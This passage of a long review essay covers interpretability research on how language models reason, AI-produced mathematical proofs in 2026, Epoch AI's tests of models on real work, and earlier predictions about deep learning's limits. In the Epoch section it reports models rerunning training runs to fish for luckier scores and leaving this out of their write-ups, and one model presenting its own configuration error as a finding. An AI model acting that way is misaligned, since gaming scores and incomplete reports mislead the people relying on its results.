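Another test checked whether many different steps can use the same pattern. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked poorly for number words and best for countries, so the France example is one of the better cases.

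Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active of these word patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive, or finding facts in a passage. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps contained the intermediate results.

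The same model can use a piece of information in two different ways. After reading a Spanish passage, Claude named García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When researchers swapped the model's internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French, it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. People who think models only continue familiar patterns and people who think models reason may each be describing part of the same network.

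The researchers compare these patterns to the *global workspace* proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many otherwise separate processes. Their other results don't depend on that comparison. Ostrow (2026) takes no position on it in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, but derives which patterns the lens tends to find, which are roughly those where a small change grows in a consistent way as it passes through the network. The lens could therefore miss steps that take some other form.

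### Turning words into variables

Unlike the questions about Texas and spiders, the task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) requires no factual knowledge. The model is given groups of three arbitrary words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and has to complete the last group. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on such patterns and took the results as evidence that human minds process symbols. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% right after two examples.

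Attention in a transformer has many parallel units called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of heads solve the task in sequence:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the words within a group. Their queries and keys carry the identity of the words, but their values mainly carry positions. What they pass on is roughly "same as the first word" instead of "cat".
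- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use the earlier groups to predict whether A or B comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that A or B stands for in the last group.

The main test used pairs of prompts like these:

| | First group | Second group | Last group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | cat dog cat | lamp fork lamp | tree shoe ? | tree |
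| Prompt 2 (ABB) | dog cat cat | fork lamp lamp | shoe tree ? | tree |

The researchers copied activations from the second prompt into the first. If the heads encoded the answer as a word, this would make no difference, since the answer to both prompts is "tree". If they encoded the rule, the model would apply ABB to "tree shoe" and answer "shoe", which is wrong for both prompts. For the first two kinds of heads, the copied activations pushed the model towards "shoe".

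When the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to do as much damage. Yang and colleagues later extended the work to 13 open models and added two kinds of analogy problems. They found the same mechanisms in three families of models, but the evidence was unclear for the much older GPT-2, which was also bad at the task.

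Joar Skalse had doubted that gradient descent would naturally produce structure that applies one operation to any value of a variable, but these heads come close to it. The abstraction is imperfect, because their outputs keep some trace of the particular words, and ABA is about as simple as a rule can be. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describes another learned mechanism, in which *deduction heads* move information up a tree of connections one level at a time, over several layers. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, 2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out any symbolic program, but does not show that training would find those weights. The experiments on trained models are therefore better evidence against a limit on training, even though they involve much simpler rules.

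### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else when it answers at once. One set of features estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to something near 92. Another set looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the 1.)

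*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar "bag of heuristics", this time in single neurons. One neuron might favour results in a certain range, and another might favour results with a certain pattern of digits. No single neuron computes the whole sum or carries digits.

This complicates Gwern's account of how a network goes from memorising sums to encoding addition, because Claude seems to have done neither. Its partial rules cover far more sums than it could have memorised, but they are not a single procedure that works for numbers of any length. A rule about numbers near 36 and 60 does not help add two ten-digit numbers. For those, the model needs other rules, or it can write out the sum and add one column at a time, as taught in school.

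Still, the partial rules are general enough to apply where nobody has asked Claude to add anything. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is the volume number plus the year before the journal was founded. That year ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and Claude predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

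On longer calculations, newer models also keep track of intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in the lens's list is 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model could still be using rules of thumb for each step, but it does the steps in the right order.

### Whether symbols have to be built in

The results bear on an old argument about whether a mind needs built-in machinery for handling symbols. In their Noema essay, Browning and LeCun describe Marcus as treating symbolic reasoning as all or nothing. On that view, a network that doesn't start with symbols and rules can only imitate reasoning, and researchers should add a hand-written symbolic part. Browning and LeCun think a network can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, much as people may have learned to use them to communicate. They point out that networks gradually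 got better at manipulating symbols, which is hard to explain if the ability is all or nothing.

Yang and colleagues' results favour Browning and LeCun on the main question, since nobody built the three kinds of heads into Llama. But the results also partly support Marcus, because the network became good at an abstract task by developing something like variables, which he and Jerry Fodor said such tasks require. Browning and LeCun had expected less, and thought the lists of numbers inside networks probably shouldn't count as discrete symbols.

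The transformer also has some built-in structure. Comparing queries with keys gives it a way to tell whether two words are the same, and keeping values separate from keys lets it use one thing to look up another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these features may have helped, but the features are part of ordinary deep learning and very different from the hand-written rules that Marcus wanted to add.

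Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now show the main abilities that once seemed to prove that human thought is symbolic. For example, networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. (Taylor Webb worked on both this paper and Yang's, so the two aren't fully independent.) Griffiths and colleagues add that the training data come from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and code. If networks learned to use symbols only because people had already invented them, that would matter for a theory of how symbols began, but it wouldn't limit what networks can do with them now.

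### Mechanisms that may not generalise

A better reply from critics is that a mechanism shown on a few prompts may not operate on others. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) separates three claims, the third of which doesn't follow from the first two: that changing a component changes the answer, that this happens again on a second set of examples, and that the component does the same job when the input format changes.

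*Function vectors* are activations that represent the task a set of examples illustrates. Changing them alters a model's behaviour, but the effect doesn't carry over reliably to prompts in a different format. The same limit may apply to Yang's result, because the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82). Llama may have one general representation of "the first word again", or several for different layouts.

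Models have a similar problem with two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies cases where a model knows both facts but can't combine them if the combination is too unlike its training data. It attributes this to a mismatch between layers, in which the middle answer isn't represented where the second step needs it. A person who can recall both facts would rarely fail this way. It should help if the model writes the middle answer down, because the answer is then available from the first layer onwards.

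*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that a mechanism is more likely to be general if it solves a problem that the model constantly faces in training. Its example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Text is full of repetition, so almost any language model benefits from one. By the same reasoning, tracking roles such as "the first word again" should be useful in many texts, while a special rule for ABA puzzles would not be.

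### Partial rules as reasoning

A collection of partial rules can amount to reasoning if the rules combine correctly in new cases. Claude's method for 36 + 59 does this over a limited range. Problems arise where no rule applies or where two rules conflict. The car-wash question looks like such a conflict, because the open models that Li and colleagues tested seemed to weigh the short distance against the need for the car. A better procedure would disregard the distance, since the need for the car makes it irrelevant.

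A model may also have a better procedure and not use it. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening one or a few internal features made six models reason in several steps when the prompt had asked for a direct answer. Their accuracy was then close to their accuracy with an explicit chain of thought. The study doesn't claim to have found the full mechanism, but its results fit the earlier evidence that telling a model to write down the situation can fix its answer to the car-wash question.

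People rely on partial rules as well. Most adults have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers and can see that 36 + 59 is a bit under 100 before they work it out. Many also accept the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with logic in this way in both people and language models. In some experiments on learning new rules, networks trained to pick up rules from examples match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic programs do.

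So using rules of thumb doesn't make a model's reasoning different in kind from a person's, but other differences may matter more. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, point out that loops of activity in the brain can keep a thought active, while a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. They also note that Claude has no lasting memory of its own experiences.

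### How much of the behaviour the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call their examples existence proofs, and acknowledge that the tools' limits bias which examples they find. Only about half of the poems they examined showed signs that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

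The patterns that the Jacobian lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, but how much they affect its behaviour depends on the task. Removing them ruins two-step reasoning and barely affects many other tasks. Nobody has a single figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, and *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of work on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues, still calls the mechanisms elusive.

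The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that models *only* recall or match surface patterns, because one clear counterexample would refute it and there are now several. The evidence doesn't show how often models reason in the ways these studies found. The studies also used models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the experiments trace how a model chooses one word or number, whereas a mathematical proof can take many thousands of tokens, and so far the methods explain very little about how a model finds one.

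## Mathematical discovery and open-ended work

In 2026, AI models settled many open questions in mathematics, some of which people had worked on for decades. The models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody had found them yet. Few tests of abstract reasoning rule out memorisation this firmly, since even a private puzzle has a designer who knows the solution. But a model might also reach a new answer by trying a great many possibilities or by combining published ideas, so how much reasoning a result required depends on what the model had to find.

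### Points that are one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, a point in the middle has four points one unit away. It has 12 points exactly five units away, because you can go five units along a row or column, or three units one way and four the other. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 points are one unit away. In larger grids, a point can have even more points at the same distance, and Erdős used this to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n.

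He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the construction in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The model replaced these with the "whole numbers" of larger and larger number systems. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, where a huge number of steps have length one in every coordinate at once. Each coordinate is a complex number, so keeping only one coordinate gives points on a flat surface, and those steps still have length one. In the mathematicians' simplified version, the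 number of pairs of points at distance one grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, where n is the number of points. This refutes the conjecture, although it makes no difference to any set of points anyone could draw.

The model produced the proof in a single attempt. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it, and he was soon convinced it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published a shorter version, a few pages long, along with their opinions of the proof.

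Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this result, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers thinks the list would be fairly short because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

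Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. He considered letting the number systems grow, but that seemed scary, with too many choices to keep track of. He warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, because nearly everyone thought Erdős was right.

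The model seems to have combined known ideas very well and to have been unusually persistent. Most of its chain of thought went into looking for a counterexample, so it was also less influenced by Erdős's opinion than people were.

### A counterexample in three lines

Another counterexample, to the *Jacobian conjecture*, followed in July. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture implied that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map also sends points that are far apart to different places.

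Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, whose title quotes his announcement. With u = 1 + xy, the map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

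The mathematician Terence Tao thinks it highly unlikely that the model found the counterexample by blind trial and error. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, he points out that the determinant could have had more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

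Mathematicians have since found a reason for the cancellation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can come from three such pairs, since any of the factors could have been the original linear polynomial. But if you change a pair only slightly, you can still tell which factor was which. The map is a disguised version of this multiplication, so it sends three distant points to the same place but keeps nearby points apart. One step in the explanation still looks like a miracle to Tao. Because the explanation came afterwards, it doesn't show how Claude found the map.

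### Proofs that no method exists

In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes. Gowers had bet in May that models would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than people had thought, and by the end of November he had won.

One of these problems compares the *determinant* and the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products, over two quintillion for a table with 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant let so much cancel that a computer can calculate it for a table that size in only a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable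 shortcut, which is the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

where n is the number of rows and c is some positive constant. A fixed power such as n¹⁰ equals exp(10 × log n), so the bound eventually overtakes every fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is enormously more than either bound, so the true cost is still unknown.

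A model can't prove something like this by finding a lucky example, because the proof has to cover infinitely many possible sequences of additions and multiplications.

The next day, OpenAI proved a limit on how fast two square tables of numbers, or matrices, can be multiplied. With the school method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. With a method that Volker Strassen discovered in the late 1960s, it multiplies the work by seven. In October, OpenAI had found a method that lowers this to about 4.8, because the number of steps for n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. The November proof showed that no method has a lower exponent. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent could go as low as 2, and he had never expected that disproving this would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A model that only repeated expert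 opinion would have got this question and Erdős's wrong.

These proofs might still rely entirely on known techniques. A better example of invention is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, it is extremely hard to compute an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard methods give. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, sent after looking at the proof. The proof depends on a code, a way of writing out a proposed solution so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few places. The model built its own code instead of using either of the ones Moshkovitz would have expected. Moshkovitz called it "completely new", bizarre and "some alien craziness".

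By Gowers's measure, an expert would need a long hint to come up with such a code. A system that could only recall or slightly vary what it had read would be very unlikely to do so. But Moshkovitz also found that the paper, written by the same model that found the proof, was impossible to read without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how this got around known impossibility results.

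### How often the models succeed

Wood points out that a published proof doesn't show how often models have claimed to prove something and been wrong. OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026), the 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

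No human mathematician has had a record like that on open problems, even if many of the 4,000 were fairly minor. But a system that succeeds 9% of the time is useful only if someone can tell which of its answers are correct. In mathematics, a program can do much of this checking. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. About 45% of the October papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

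Such checking lets mathematicians trust proofs that nobody could read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person still has to check that the statement Lean verified is the one mathematicians care about, but that part is short.

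### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders compared the results with a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

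Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

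A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who made the same mistake would have to redo the experiment, even if the rest of the report was tidy.

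No model passed any task, though this is partly because of how the tasks were selected. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks as models master them, models will always fail the remaining tasks.

Epoch also tested whether models can carry out a research project from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a new method of training language models after pre-training. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable's method achieved none of SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how slow its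 method was, apparently by copying earlier methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention it in its write-up.

The comparison is a bit harsh, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas for training methods fail. Many human teams with the same budget might have done no better. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, couldn't match its score either. So models have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying out this kind of research.

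### Why the results differ so much

Training explains part of the contrast. Models learn much of their reasoning from problems with checkable answers, but no program can reliably check whether a chart is clear or a research question is interesting. If this difference matters, models should do better on tasks with a definite answer, and Hong and colleagues found that the models they tested were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Training that rewards a higher score may also have taught Sol and Fable to raise the score by rerunning the experiment.

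Failed attempts are also much less of a burden in mathematics. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, ten independent tries give it an 89% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker can find the one that worked. With ten attempts at a research article, an editor has to read all ten. A model can also explore more within a single attempt. Scientific American notes that people were unlikely to pursue such a tedious construction for the unit distance problem without some hint that it would work.

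A model equally good at mathematics and office work would therefore still get different results in the two. OpenAI could publish the successes and leave out the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress, whereas every failure in Epoch's test lowered the score.

But a model also has to decide what to pursue. In mathematics, people had usually done part of this for it. Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from working through whole lists of problems that mathematicians had written down, and the statement of a problem defines what counts as success. In Epoch's tasks, the model itself had to judge which finding mattered and which looked suspicious.

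Fable 5.1 also had to judge when to give up. It started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, although the method works. The unit distance model, by contrast, kept trying ideas until one succeeded. One possible reason for the difference is that a step in a proof is either right or wrong, while a disappointing experiment can result from a bad idea, a programming mistake or bad luck, and it takes judgement to tell which.

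Missing context may explain some of this. An employee knows what colleagues rejected last month and what readers complained about. A contractor usually doesn't, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level on the data-centre task, which fits this explanation. But context can't explain everything. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still crammed far too much into one chart. The clearest sign that models also lack judgement is that GPT-6 Astra didn't notice that its own token limit had caused the missing answers, which it could have done without inside knowledge of Epoch.

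### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do.

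The gap between mathematics and open-ended work is real, but it isn't clear that the gap is growing, because AI agents are getting better at open-ended work too. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, an agent completes well enough for a paying client. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects to that standard, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out, though part of the rise comes from better software around the models. In Epoch's test, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic, but nobody has a common scale for comparing it with progress in open-ended work.

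The two categories also overlap. A program can verify a finished proof, but it can't determine which definitions to try or whether an unfinished argument is worth continuing. A mathematician or a model may have to make hundreds of such choices before finding out if any were right. A system that could only handle tasks with immediate feedback would have had little chance of proving VP ≠ VNP. So models have some of the judgement that open-ended work needs, at least in a subject where they have had an enormous amount of practice.

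### Deep reasoning in some places

The claim that models' reasoning is shallow in general is no longer plausible. These answers were new, so the models could not have remembered them, and surface cues were misleading on both the unit distance problem and matrix multiplication. A model that lost track after a few steps couldn't write long proofs that Lean accepts.

The critics' description still fits some failures in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra took a missing answer to mean that a model couldn't solve the problem. That is often the reason, but in this case the cause was a setting Astra itself had chosen. This is much the same mistake as advising someone to walk to the car wash because it is close. Whether a model reasons well seems to depend on the task and on what it practised in training, so a brilliant proof is weak evidence of how well it will handle an experiment.

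The mathematical results don't rule out a remaining limit to deep learning either. If deep learning learns well only where feedback is plentiful, that limit would appear in mathematics last.

The unevenness can shrink, however. Early in 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, in contrast to subjects like optimisation. By the end of the year, models had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, and proved the Riemann hypothesis. But a program can check proofs in both subjects. Outside mathematics, skill carries over less predictably. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but it was 17 points behind on Epoch's own work.

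## Whether earlier limits appeared and what became of them

If a limit on deep learning would appear in mathematics last, its absence there is weak evidence that it is absent in other subjects. Another way to look for limits is to check what happened to the ones people predicted.

### What 25 experts thought was missing

In 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limitations of deep learning. More than half worked on AI, and the rest came from fields such as psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience. Cremer asked them what deep learning would never be able to do and which limitations others seemed to overlook. The interviews compared deep learning with a system that has the cognitive abilities an average adult uses in paid work.

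The interviews produced 40 limitations. Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their arguments and didn't count how many held each view, so the list doesn't show which limits most researchers expected. She also identified five questions on which optimists and pessimists disagreed:

- whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively
- whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism
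- whether they can learn causal models that explain their surroundings, and whether they need to
- whether planning will emerge by itself in a sufficiently complex training environment
- whether a system has to learn by acting in the real world

Some of the experts' guesses look right in hindsight, though often only partly. One optimist thought small improvements, such as training networks on code from GitHub, could lead to superintelligence. Code did become very important, but this expert was thinking of a kind of network that today's leading models don't use. One pessimist suspected deep learning wouldn't get much further because it needed large amounts of labelled data and fairly well-defined tasks. Pre-training on text removed the need for most of the labels. The point about well-defined tasks has held up much better, as the contrast between proofs and Epoch AI's office work shows.

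### Ten of the limitations in 2026

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) restated the limitations as 34 abilities that deep learning had not yet achieved. Here is how ten of them stand in December 2026.

| Ability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Overcome | Networks learn most of it from 100 million words or fewer |
| Mathematical reasoning, including finding proofs | Overcome | Models proved VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture |
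| Variable binding, or attaching symbols to what a network has learned so that it can reuse it | Overcome | Llama can apply one rule to arbitrary words, and newer models write long programs and proofs full of variables |
| Common sense | Partly overcome | The best models usually apply it in text, but not reliably, and there is little evidence outside text |
| Causal reasoning | Partly overcome | GPT-6 Astra works out what a game's controls do, but it also mistook the effect of its own token limit for a finding about other models |
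| Applying lessons from one area to another | Partly overcome | Some models solve most grid puzzles and almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Learning from little data | Partly overcome | A few examples in a prompt are often enough, but only after training on trillions of words |
| Coping with messy situations where feedback is slow or unclear | Partly overcome | Agents do days of engineering work, but Claude Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of a set of freelance projects acceptably |
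| Choosing a good measure of success | Standing | Two models repeated training runs until one scored better by luck |
| Continual learning | Standing | Developers still fix a model's weights before release, and notes are only a partial substitute |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Someone judging the behaviour of a whole system could say the limit on continual learning has been partly overcome, because a model with good notes improves at a project. The two models that fished for better scores were also not the newest.

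The experts were describing the deep learning of their time, so they weren't necessarily wrong about the items marked "overcome", and optimists named limitations too. Still, all ten items come from a list of things deep learning had yet to achieve, and eight are now at least partly overcome.

Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped which abilities they expected to unlock others, and picked out two as "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas. One was symbol-like representation, which they thought would help with grammar, mathematics and forming concepts. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. They expected it to help with continual learning, changing data and delayed rewards.

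The map was only the two authors' guess, which they called preliminary, but it has been fairly accurate. Models developed something like symbols and became very good at mathematics. Their memory is still awkward, and most of the abilities that depend on it are incomplete. Grammar is an exception, because GPT-2 could already write sentences with new grammatical structures, although researchers found no clear evidence that it had the symbol-like mechanism they later found in Llama. If the map is roughly right, continual learning belongs to a different branch from common sense, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

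### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus made his own list in January 2018, in a paper whose short title, *Deep learning*, is also that of Ngo's blog post about it. Marcus argued that deep learning

1. needs too much data
2. learns superficial solutions that transfer poorly
3. has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure
4. struggles with open-ended inference
5. is not transparent
6. doesn't combine well with prior knowledge
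7. can't inherently tell causation from correlation
8. assumes a largely stable world
9. gives answers that people can't fully trust
10. is hard to engineer with.

The third and fourth limits have mostly disappeared. Ngo's *Deep learning* summarises one piece of evidence for the third, an experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "jump around left twice". The best network got 99.9% on new commands similar to those in its training, but 20.8% on longer ones built by the same rules. Models that can write a proof with many nested steps have clearly overcome that difficulty.

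The sixth limit disappeared in a way Marcus didn't expect. He thought it was hard to give a network a fact such as "all men are mortal" directly, but a user can now type the fact into the prompt. He also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. Current chatbots can use the word after reading that definition.

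The first, second and seventh concerns are partly overcome, for the reasons in the table. In 2018 Ngo noted that a leading game-playing network needed about 83 hours of play to match people at an Atari game that a person could pick up in minutes. GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people in an unfamiliar game, but only after enormous training. Transparency has improved a little. The last three concerns mostly remain, since a model's weights don't update as the world changes and even the best models make strange mistakes that engineers can't predict.

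Marcus thought that most of these problems came from a single deeper problem. He had demonstrated it in 1997 with much the same test as Skalse's example of copying binary numbers. He trained small networks only on even numbers, and when he gave one the number 15, it output 14. Adding more units or layers didn't help. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond the region the examples cover.

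A network like that would probably still fail today, but language models can copy odd numbers because attention lets them copy any token and because their training text covers a far wider range of examples. Marcus's *Deep learning* mentions that researchers could widen the range of training examples. It suggests that this is more useful for images than for language, but it turned out to be extremely useful for language as well.

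His firmest prediction, which was wrong about text, was that common-sense problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for" and that entirely different tools would be needed alongside it.

### Marcus's report card

In 2022 Marcus published a more famous article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He graded it himself in 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every claim "still true" or pending and called the article "right on the money".

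The claims aren't equally informative. Saying that AI is full of hype was a safe bet. Whether any radiologist had lost a job to deep learning depended on hospitals and the law as well as on networks. The claim that machines don't "genuinely understand" language is hard to grade without a test for understanding. Marcus also wrote that systems often make stupid errors, which was true and still is, as the car-wash question shows, but those errors could be becoming rarer.

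The claims about particular tasks became outdated sooner. The report card described driverless cars as having no commercial rollout, but Waymo's cars have now covered more than 200 million miles. In early 2025 Marcus conceded that the article hadn't anticipated how good Deep Research would be at its job of searching the web and writing reports for OpenAI's users. He thought the rest of the article was "bang on".

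Marcus mainly argued that scaling alone wouldn't produce general intelligence and that deep learning would be only one part of the solution, which is a narrower claim than his title suggested. Whether he was right is still open and depends on what counts as scaling alone.

### A forecast from March 2025

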